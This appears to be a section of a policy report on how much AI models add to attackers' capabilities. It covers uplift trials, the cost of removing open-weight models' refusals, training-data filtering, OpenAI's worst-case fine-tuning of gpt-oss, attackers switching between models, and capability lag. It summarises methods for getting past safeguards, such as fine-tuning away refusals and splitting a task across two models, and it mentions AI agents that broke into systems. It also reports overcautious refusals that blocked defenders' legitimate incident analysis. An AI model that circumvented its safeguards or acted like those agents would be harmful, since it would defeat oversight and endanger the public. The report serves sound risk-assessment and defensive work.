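In a pilot published in 2026, Tech Against Terrorism tested a method that needs no human participants. It collected nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It then ran equivalent web searches automatically, compiled what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded how much each model's answer added beyond that.

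Fifteen of the 27 models went beyond the public information in at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Nine of them gave accurate, usable instructions. This is direct evidence against the common claim that AI models only repeat what anyone could find with a search engine.

"At least one" is a low bar, however. Suppose each model answered 20 such questions and each answer had a 4% chance of going beyond public information. About 56% of models would then do so at least once, the same proportion as 15 out of 27. A model that usually adds nothing can therefore count the same as one that adds something every time, and a few grading mistakes could change the total a lot. The share of answers that add something is more useful. In the pilot, about a third of all answers helped with building weapons or preparing mass-casualty attacks more than search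 results would have.

The test also mixes knowledge with willingness to answer. When Tech Against Terrorism changed only the stated reason for a request, from causing harm to doing research, the share of requests that models fulfilled rose from 17% to 42%. A model that did well may know a great deal but refuse to share it, which offers little reassurance if the model is open-weight.

The method may overestimate or underestimate uplift, depending on the attacker. A novice may search less well than the automated system did, and so gain more from a model than the test suggests. The pilot also allowed no follow-up questions or second attempts. But a patient attacker could keep searching for weeks, and so may gain less from a model than the test suggests. Like any comparison with the internet alone, the test cannot separate what a new model adds from what older models already offered.

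### Why written tasks and laboratory trials disagree

Zhang and colleagues found large uplift on written tasks using models from mid-2025, but the Active Site trial found no significant uplift in the laboratory with models from the same period. Part of the difference is statistical, because so few people completed the laboratory tasks that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, whereas a written study collects many answers from each person.

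Written questions also differ from laboratory work because they describe the problem and include the details needed to solve it. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, know which details to give the model, and carry out its advice by hand.

Scores on written answers can overstate what people could do in practice, because a partly right answer can earn points while one serious mistake can ruin an experiment. The biologists with Mythos Preview earned 64% of the points but wrote no protocol that would have worked. Mistakes are also hard to see on paper. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people with AI who said they were completely certain were right only about 45% of the time.

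Written trials may also underestimate what people could eventually achieve, because participants can't test their first plan and improve it. Outside a trial, someone whose experiment fails learns that the plan was wrong and can go back to the model with the result.

A written trial can sometimes provide reassurance about a model, although it cannot establish that an attack would succeed. If many people use a model skilfully, with its refusals removed, and still plan no better than a control group, the model probably adds little to planning. RAND's trial was too small to support that conclusion, and its models refused too often. Amazon's biology result comes closer to supporting it, but only for one model and for people with limited training.

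The newest models offer less of this reassurance. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. Its case that the model falls short of the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, depends largely on flaws experts still find in the model's ideas and plans. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic said better prompting and software could probably fix some of them, such as invented citations and a tendency to lose track of requirements in long sessions.

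A laboratory trial can rule out a very large effect on hands-on work, but only for people like its participants and for the models they used. The Active Site result does not carry over to trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that novices lack and can better catch a model's mistakes. Trained biologists gained substantially on written tasks, but there appears to be no published trial of how much AI helps them in the laboratory. The result also does not carry over to hacking, which requires no laboratory work and where a model can do much of the work itself.

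## What would it cost an attacker to adapt an open-weight model?

In several of the trials described so far, developers supplied versions of their closed models without the usual safeguards. Attackers can't request such a version, but they can adapt an open-weight model themselves. The cost of doing so determines how much of the model's ability they can use.

An attacker may have to pay to remove a model's refusals, to train it to do something it could not do before, or both. Removing refusals is usually cheap, but it only unlocks abilities the model already has, so the result is only as dangerous as what the developer taught it. The cost of adding new abilities varies enormously with what the attacker wants the model to learn.

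### Removing refusals

Meta invested heavily in training its Llama 2-Chat models to refuse harmful requests. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, undid almost all of that training with one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. *Badllama 3* (2024) did the same to Meta's next generation of models. Two tests from 2026 cover much larger models from the Chinese company Moonshot. *White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model*, a forum post, covers Kimi K2.5, and *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) is by researchers at FAR.AI.

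| Model | Parameters | Year of test | Computing cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | 70 billion | 2023 | Under $200 | Refusals fell to about 1% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 2024 | Under $0.50 | Safety training removed |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 2024 | Under $2.50 | Safety training removed |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 2026 | $650, perhaps $150 to repeat | Refusals only partly removed |
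| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 trillion | 2026 | Almost nothing beyond running the model | Compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.3% to as much as 99.4% |

Better techniques explain much of the fall in price between 2023 and 2024. According to *Badllama 3*, removing safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

The Kimi K2.5 result is the exception. The post's author easily cut the model's bias towards the Chinese Communist Party in English from about half of answers to 7%, but had much less success with refusals. The author suspects that the developer added the bias artificially, whereas a model's reluctance to do harm comes from many parts of its training. If so, refusals in some large models may be harder to remove than the Llama results suggest. Attackers may not need to remove them, since Struppek and colleagues got round Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals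 without changing the model. The two tests used different approaches on different models, so they don't show whether refusals are getting stronger or weaker.

An attacker could also start from a raw model, which has never learned to refuse, but would have to teach it to follow instructions. *Token Buncher* (2025), which proposes a defence against harmful fine-tuning, puts this training at 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, compared with 1 to 1.83 for stripping a finished model of its safeguards. At a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $1,500 to $7,700 for the raw model and $3 to $5.50 for the finished one. Attackers will therefore prefer the finished model, but if a developer published only the raw version, a moderately funded group could still adapt it.

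For many people, lack of expertise is a bigger obstacle than computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. But only one person has to remove them and share the result. *Badllama 3* notes that the changes fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which other people can apply to their own copies of the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are already versions of thousands of open-weight text models tuned to disable their safeguards. Most attackers therefore need no training data or expertise of their own to adapt a popular model, because they can download someone else's work.

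Some of these versions may be accidental. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for measuring what a model can do without its safeguards, includes the case of a company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data. Such training can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. If the company then publishes the fine-tuned model or offers it as a service, an attacker can use it without paying for adaptation.

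Removing refusals could also damage the model, which would make the low prices misleading. Lermen and colleagues found that their modified models kept their performance on two general benchmarks. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compares two approaches and finds that the loss of quality depends on which one is used. The approach that better preserved answers to harmless questions also needed less computing, so an attacker does not have to pay more for a better model. These tests cover general ability, however, and might miss damage that appears only in long or unusual tasks.

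### Running the model

After removing the refusals, the attacker still has to run the model, and for the largest models this can cost more than adapting them. Kimi K2.5 costs about $18 an hour to run on rented hardware, so about 36 hours of use costs as much as the whole experiment in the post, which cost $650. A hundred hours would cost about $1,800, which the novice in the risk model by Clymer and colleagues could afford on a budget of less than $30,000.

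Smaller models are much easier to run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the larger of the two open-weight models fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, and that the smaller one runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. An attacker may therefore settle for a smaller, weaker model.

Making a model more capable without changing its size does not change the hourly price of running it, but the attacker may need to run it for many more hours. An attacker who has the model attempt a break-in hundreds of times pays for every attempt, and so for much more running time than someone who asks it a few questions.

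### Adding ability that the model lacks

Removing a model's refusals will not give it dangerous knowledge it never learned, so a developer can try to protect an open-weight model by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

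O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. The original questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and used a second version in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

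Next they tried to restore the filtered models' missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific text on the subject. This took 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights slightly. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas attackers can usually undo defences added at the end of training within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the rival defence the researchers tested.

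The main objection is that 10,000 steps are still cheap. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which costs about $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, acknowledge that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Multiplying the attacker's work by more than ten is a technical advance, but it offers little protection if the original attack cost almost nothing.

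The $100 attack largely failed, though, so a successful one would cost more, and nobody knows how much. The computing needed for each step rises roughly in proportion to a model's size, so repeating the attack on a model 100 times as large would cost around $10,000. But larger models tend to learn more from each example and might need fewer steps. There appear to be no published measurements of how this kind of resistance changes with size, so the result for small models is weak evidence about larger ones, which matter most.

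Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power, although Casper and colleagues consider this uncertain. If the missing knowledge is in published papers, an attacker can collect them. If it exists mainly in the heads of a few specialists, the attacker has to get them to write it down, and an attacker who can recruit such people needs the model much less.

An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of training the model on it. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. A second defence blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this weakness matters less than it seems, because anyone who can find the right passage can read it without a model.

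This reply is only partly convincing. It fits the long virology problem in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, where everyone had the relevant paper and the models made no significant difference. But a novice may not understand the passage, and a model with web search may find it when the novice could not. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model without biology knowledge might also search the field badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

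Filtering does not always work. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved the text it used from several biology-related datasets. After OpenAI removed the model's refusals, it did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the halving. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering probably matter a great deal. A model trained on half as much of the same material may still learn from it.

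Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data because it overlaps with the knowledge needed to write and defend software. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general programming skills. If this worked, an attacker who gets past the model's refusals will get poor help with hacking. The 99.4% compliance rate doesn't show whether it worked, because it measures how often the model helps, not how useful that help would be to an attacker.

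### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the most thorough published test of what an attacker could get from an open-weight model. Before releasing the 117-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the company tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. This is worst-case fine-tuning, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, expertise in machine learning, strong training tools and the ability to collect specialised data. In RAND's ranking of hacking operations, a budget of that size belongs to OC4, the level of many foreign intelligence agencies. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used the same in-house tools it uses to train its reasoning models.

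The study also assumes that the attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. According to OpenAI's model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $4 million to $6 million at $2 to $3 an hour, also a seven-figure sum. The imagined attacker might therefore be able to afford the final training run, and mainly lacks the expertise, the data and the money for failed experiments.

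OpenAI first reduced the model's refusal rate to nearly zero without lowering its score on a general science benchmark. It then trained one version further in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in hacking. It compared the biology version with its own closed model o3, which it had judged below its "High" threshold, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

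| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten knowledge about making biological threats | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Solving problems in unpublished procedures | Lower | Significantly higher |

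Every model scored below OpenAI's benchmark for human experts on both tests of laboratory procedures. SecureBio ran four further tests, on which the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available from open-weight models, but would not significantly advance it.

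Most of the model's improvement in biology came from removing its refusals and giving it a browser, so an attacker with far less than seven figures could probably have got much of the same benefit. Teaching the model more biology was the expensive part and seems to have added less. The model was still worse than experts at finding errors in procedures, even after OpenAI made extra training data for that task.

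The training in hacking achieved even less. OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on unseen professional-level challenges rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain, and stayed three percentage points below o3's. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks that take a sequence of steps to attack, and none of the models completed any of them unaided.

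The methods that had worked in biology helped little with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned version did not try to use the browser in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Its most common failures, which had little to do with hacking, were managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, and none raised the score by more than four percentage points.

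An attacker could also have the model attempt a task repeatedly. OpenAI estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone searching for flaws in a private copy of a program could fail that often without being noticed, but someone attacking a live network would probably attract attention.

The hacking result is no longer a good guide to other models, because OpenAI now has a model that may have reached the "Critical" level. If general weaknesses such as poor planning limited gpt-oss, a later model that plans well could be far more dangerous without any specialised training.

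### Did OpenAI compare the models fairly?

OpenAI put much more effort into its own model than into rival models. It did not fine-tune the rivals for harm, and it used prompts to get around their refusals instead of removing the refusals. In most tests, the rivals also had no browser. OpenAI's researchers say they therefore underestimated the worst the rivals could do. This makes the baseline too low and the estimate of added risk too high.

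A little algebra shows when this reasoning holds. Let G be the highest score that any attacker could get from gpt-oss, and R the highest that any attacker could get from the best rival. The evaluators fall short of these by some amounts, g for gpt-oss and r for the rival. The difference they measure is

(G − g) − (R − r) = (G − R) + (r − g)

The true difference is G − R, so the study overstates it if r is larger than g, meaning that the evaluators missed more of the rival's ability than of their own model's. Given how unequal the effort was, the comparison was probably biased towards finding added risk in this way. It still found little, which makes the conclusion more convincing.

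A fairer comparison in the same study had a similar result. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss as released, without a browser, another open-weight model already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests.

Neither comparison accounts for cost. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b runs on a single GPU. For an attacker who can't run Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b may therefore add more than the scores suggest. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that models could differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run, and that they did not measure this.

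How much gpt-oss appeared to add also depended on which models it was compared with. SecureBio had compared it only with DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and in OpenAI's follow-up tests they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. If gpt-oss had been released a few weeks earlier, it would therefore have appeared to add more to what attackers could already do.

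### Can one developer stand in for every future attacker?

OpenAI has better training tools than almost any attacker and knows its own model well. It also had biological datasets that, as its researchers point out, a novice probably could not have assembled. If a company in this position can't make a model much more dangerous, most attackers who tried the same thing in the same year would probably fail too. The test may well overestimate the danger from novices.

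OpenAI's finding is much weaker evidence about what the most successful attacker will eventually achieve. OpenAI tested the model once, before release, but attackers can keep working on it for years with techniques that nobody had in 2025. The time needed to remove refusals fell from hundreds of GPU-hours to minutes in two years, and a similar advance in adding abilities to a model would make a finding from 2025 out of date.

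Many attackers may also work on the model, and only one has to find something the developer missed. Suppose 100 groups work independently and each has a 2% chance of discovering a much better way to adapt the model. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. These figures are invented, and real groups often try the same things, which lowers the chance. But if a group that succeeds publishes its adaptation, others who could not have made it can soon use it.

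OpenAI's researchers list several ways they may have fallen short of the maximum. Their training data were fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, although other studies had got better results by dividing the work among several agents. They also did not restore the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which might have helped more than the training they did.

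An attacker may be able to use a model that someone else later adapts for a legitimate purpose. In its review of the study, METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could use the start-up's version without paying for the training or knowing how to do it. OpenAI assumed an attacker who works alone with a fixed budget, which leaves out this case, and did not ask METR to consider it.

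### METR's review and OpenAI's response

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise its method before the release. They saw an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and METR also saw results from trial runs on o4-mini. OpenAI limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 working days, and METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to the unpublished draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

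METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It judges that OpenAI carried out five of the six and partly addressed the other. Some of the changes affected the results. An early version of the test on published laboratory procedures had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again. OpenAI also added training data on finding errors in procedures, reported how much of the improvement came from removing refusals, and stated what resources it assumed an attacker would have.

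That test on procedures was unusually important because it was the only one of the four biology tests OpenAI was using on which o3 had not already beaten the human experts. Whether a model counted as "High" might therefore depend heavily on it. Another reviewer recommended dropping the test from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, explaining that it gave information no other test provided.

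OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for the "High" level. It told METR that it had set its biology and chemistry thresholds internally before testing, but it did not disclose them or its reasoning. Readers can therefore see how gpt-oss compares with other models, but cannot check how close it came to the level at which OpenAI would have considered it too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards.

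By OpenAI's count, the reviewers made 22 recommendations, and it acted on 11. It rejected a request to use a stronger method of drawing out the model's ability in every test, because partial trials had suggested that the gain would be small. This was reasonable under a deadline, but it leaves some doubt about whether the test found the worst case. A review with at most about three weeks for the work could improve the estimate, but it couldn't establish that nobody would ever do better.

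### Few developers publish such tests

In October 2025, Casper and colleagues identified the ten organisations with the most downloads among those that had released general-purpose models that year, and read the documentation for each one's most popular model or model family. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety, at least briefly. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported testing what happened when someone tampered with its model. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer has published a test of harmful fine-tuning done before release, though they acknowledge that other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

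The shortage of published worst-case results makes later comparisons less reliable. OpenAI said that it did not have the capacity to fine-tune all the rival models, and a smaller developer would have even less. If each developer published a worst-case result for its own model, the next developer could use those results as its baseline. Without them, it has to test its rivals' models as downloaded or pay to adapt them itself.

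At the prices outsiders have reported, a company that can afford to train a trillion-parameter model could spend less than $1,000 to check how easily the model's refusals can be removed. Cost therefore does not explain why developers leave out even the simpler tests. Testing for added ability costs much more and needs specialists in biology or hacking, but a developer could still start with a small budget and report what that budget achieved. Outside researchers can do some of this work once the weights are public, although Casper and colleagues note that some developers' legal terms discourage it. After release, however, the developer can no longer withhold the model if the result is bad.

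## Would an attacker refused by one model use another?

An attacker who can't use a new model can switch to another only if he knows about it, can get it, and can use it well enough to get similar help. This switch is called substitution. Anyone can already download open-weight models with the refusals removed, and if attackers would use one of these instead, the new model adds only its advantage over them. People who measure a new model against a post-AI baseline assume that substitution will happen, as do companies whose policies allow weaker safeguards once a rival has released a comparable model.

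Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) consider a company that weakens its safeguards because an equally capable rival model has weaker ones. They say this leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They question whether attackers know enough or can always switch easily, and think attackers would probably gain something from using both.

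### When only some attackers switch

In the invented example, attackers succeed 1% of the time with the internet alone, 2% with the AI models already public, and 2.4% with the new model. If every attacker who can't use the new model switches to the older ones, the new model adds 0.4 percentage points. If half switch and half use only the internet, the success rate without the new model is 1.5%, and the new model adds 0.9 points.

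In general, let s be the share of attackers who would switch. Write p₁ for the success rate with the new model, pₐ for the rate with the best alternative model, and pᵢ for the rate with the internet alone. Then

Added success rate = p₁ − [s × pₐ + (1 − s) × pᵢ]

With the figures above, this comes to 0.4 + (1 − s) percentage points, so each 10% of attackers who would not switch adds 0.1 points. The developer imagined earlier, who promised stronger safeguards for any release that adds at least one successful attack a year, would need those safeguards if at most 40% of attackers would switch. Two analysts who agree on every test result can still disagree about the release if they assume different values of s.

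Some attackers might also give up, making their success rate without the new model zero. If half switch to another model, 30% fall back on the internet and 20% give up, the overall success rate without the new model is 1.3%, and the new model adds 1.1 percentage points.

### Do attackers know about the alternatives?

An attacker refused by one model has many alternatives. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models with their refusals removed that people uploaded to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, often in a compressed form that is easier to run on ordinary computers.

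The security company ReliaQuest found members of online crime forums discussing which models to use, weighing capability, reliability, cost and control. People who read these forums probably know that uncensored models exist.

But someone choosing among thousands of models may not know which are any good. Williams and colleagues suggest that attackers might choose a famous model over a more capable one they have never heard of. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, even participants who had access to several leading models could not tell which was best. If the famous model then loses its safeguards, these attackers get better help without searching for it. Published worst-case tests could also help attackers choose a model.

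A few accounts also supply many of these models. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, so Hugging Face could make such models harder to find by removing a few accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removing models from hosting sites significantly hinders many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find copies elsewhere.

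### Is switching cheap?

An attacker can switch between chatbots in minutes. Claims Journal (2026) reports that a hacker who broke into Mexican government systems turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or needed more information. According to the security company Gambit, ChatGPT advised the hacker on moving through the victims' networks, but OpenAI says its tools refused. If OpenAI is right, switching to ChatGPT did not help this attacker.

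Switching from a closed model to an open-weight one is usually harder. The attacker has to install the model and own or rent suitable hardware. A company that hosts open-weight models can do this work for the attacker, but it can also monitor them, which some attackers want to avoid.

A skilled organisation can still switch models quickly, as Hugging Face did after an AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff first asked leading closed models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own servers and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But few attackers know as much about open-weight models as Hugging Face does, so this is close to the easiest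 case for switching.

Ease of use matters a lot, even when alternatives have existed for years. People could already make sexual images of real people with open image models if they were willing to set them up. In early 2026, the Grok image generator, built into the social network X, let users do it with no setup, and many did. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses the case to distinguish harm that takes specialist effort from harm that a product allows "out of the box". Much of the harm probably came from people who would never have installed an open model, so the older tools were not a full substitute for Grok.

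Fear of monitoring can push attackers towards open-weight models even if no closed model has refused them. SecurityBrief UK, a trade publication, describes ReliaQuest's finding that criminals increasingly prefer open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. They accept weaker results because no company can cut them off halfway through a task. But ReliaQuest found that the leading closed models still attract criminals who want better output, and that prompts for getting round those models' refusals continue to circulate.

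Many attackers may have no need to switch. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, describes logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected from attackers' computers. Most of the time, an attacker only had to claim permission for the model to comply. In the logs' one clear case of substitution, a model refused and the attacker switched to an uncensored one, which did the task. The logs come from programs that use cloud-based models, so they would miss attackers who had already moved entirely to private models.

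### Are two models more useful than one?

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether an attacker could do more harm with two models than with either alone. They paired a capable closed model, which refused harmful requests, with a weaker open-weight model, which usually complied but often lacked the skill to do the task. The attacker gave the closed model only work that looked harmless and left the rest to the weaker one.

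On a test of writing deliberately insecure software, the most striking pair of models succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model exceeded about 3% alone. Splitting the task the same way but giving both parts to one model helped much less, so most of the gain came from combining the models. The closed model never had to produce anything harmful, so stronger refusals would not have prevented the result.

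The gain varied a lot. Another open-weight model succeeded 25% of the time alone and only 31% of the time when paired with the same closed model. Jones and colleagues used artificial programming tasks and had a third AI model judge the answers. All the models are now obsolete, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but attackers can still divide work between models.

Some attackers do use another model. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking criminal or small group that broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in early 2026. The attacker used one commercial AI service to write tools and plan attacks, and a second for extra help inside particular victims' networks. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that the state-linked users OpenAI had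 caught typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plans with other models. Neither account shows how much the attackers would have achieved with one model.

If models work better together, a release can add more than comparing models one at a time would suggest. Suppose attackers in the invented example succeed 3% of the time when they use the new model alongside the older ones, up from 2% without it. The new model then adds one percentage point, even if every attacker would have switched to an older model without it.

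### Why novices and organised groups differ

An organised group can assign someone to try several models, rent servers and fix whatever goes wrong. It also has more to lose than a novice if an AI company reports it to the police, so it has more reason to set up a private model before it is ever refused. A novice is more likely to use a familiar product, and may not be able to tell whether a substitute is giving good advice.

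A group may also not need another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The wider organisation had hundreds of staff and reported using open-weight models on its own computers, so either people or another model could have finished the plan. The campaign attracted almost no attention online, but nothing suggests that ChatGPT's refusal was the reason.

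Novice hackers can often fall back on tools older than modern AI. Hughes and colleagues studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, and found that people with little skill got less use out of AI coding tools than out of ready-made attack scripts. Most criminals who adopted AI used mainstream products instead of tools built for crime, and the researchers saw encouraging signs that safeguards on these products were limiting new kinds of harm. A novice in biology has no equivalent of a ready-made script, so having to fall back on the internet may set him back more.

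These differences affect the calculation, because the attackers most likely to switch are also the most likely to succeed. Suppose novices and organised groups each make half of the attempts in the invented example, with these success rates:

| Tools | Novices | Organised groups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1% |
| Models already public | 0.4% | 3.6% | 2% |
| New model | 0.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% |

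If every group switches and no novice does, half of all attackers still switch, but the success rate without the new model is now 1.9%, the average of 3.6% and 0.2%, so the new model adds 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.9. Applying one average switching rate to everyone would overstate the total increase. Assuming that everyone switches would understate the change for novices, whose chance of success the new model multiplies by 2.5, compared with only about 1.2 for the groups.

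### The case that restriction mostly burdens honest users

If determined attackers move to another model, restrictions do the most harm to the people who obey them. Hugging Face's defenders lost time to safeguards, while the company points out that their attacker was bound by no usage policy. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that such refusals will drive customers from American companies to Chinese ones. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools out of the wrong hands.

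*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) adds that restrictions push people towards unmonitored services, which reduces what authorities can see without reducing the danger proportionately. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

The argument is strong for well-funded attackers, but these examples don't show that it holds for everyone else. Chip smugglers have a lot of money at stake, unlike most people a chatbot refuses. The employees broke rules to use public tools, which suggests that people like convenience, and an uncensored model on a private server is usually less convenient. Both examples also include only people who got around a restriction, not those who gave up.

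A developer can also spare honest users some of the burden, without opening a model to everyone, by checking who its customers are and giving approved defenders fewer restrictions. Gomes himself expects restrictions would displace fewer people if they came with supervised alternatives. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

### What would settle the question

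Criminologists use the term "displacement" for an offender's move to another target, place or method. For many kinds of crime, they have found that some offenders move and others stop when an opportunity closes. The criminal in the AWS case moved on to easier victims whenever a network was well defended. But displacement rates for other crimes may be a poor guide to AI, because an attacker can copy an open-weight model for free, whereas a burglar who meets a better lock has to find another house.

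The most useful figure would be the share of attackers who respond to a refusal in each of four ways: rephrasing the request, switching to another model, using older tools or giving up. AI companies can't work this out from their own records, because a user who leaves for a private model looks much the same as one who gives up. Casper and colleagues note that real-world use of open-weight models is hard to track. Companies could find some users who move between closed services by comparing records, as OpenAI did when it confirmed that it and Anthropic had caught the same attacker.

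Logs from attackers' own computers, like those Talos collected, can show what happened after a refusal, including whether the attacker switched to a private model. Researchers would need to count the outcomes of every refusal in a large set of logs, not only the memorable ones. They could also compare attacks before and after a company tightens its filters or a hosting site removes uncensored models, using similar services that made no such change as a control.

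In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considers the open-weight model GLM-5.3 comparable to Anthropic's Mythos in hacking ability. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence of new harm, which suggests that attackers don't immediately exploit every model they can get. He became less confident in late October, after a surge in reports of serious software flaws. Such reports can come from defenders as well as attackers, so they don't show who was using the model.

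A trial could measure switching directly. Researchers would give volunteers a harmless task and a model that refuses to help with it, offer a reward for finishing, and let them use any other tool. Repeating the trial with novices and professionals would give a value of s for each group. However, volunteers would have no reason to fear the police, and they might give up sooner than someone determined to do harm.

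## How fast does the baseline move?

An attacker who is refused can switch to other models, and those models keep improving. A closed model may do something this month that no open-weight model can, but an open-weight model often matches it a few months later. Capability lag is the time between when a capability first appears in any model and when it appears in one that attackers can freely use. It is close to what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", and it largely determines how long a release keeps adding to what attackers could do anyway.

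### Measuring the lag

The simplest method is to give the same tasks to an open-weight model and a series of older closed ones, find the closed model that scored about the same, and count the months between the two releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short hacking tasks with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, so the lag was four months.

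A single set of tasks can favour one model by accident. The research group Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) therefore combine many benchmarks into an index, then find when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score.

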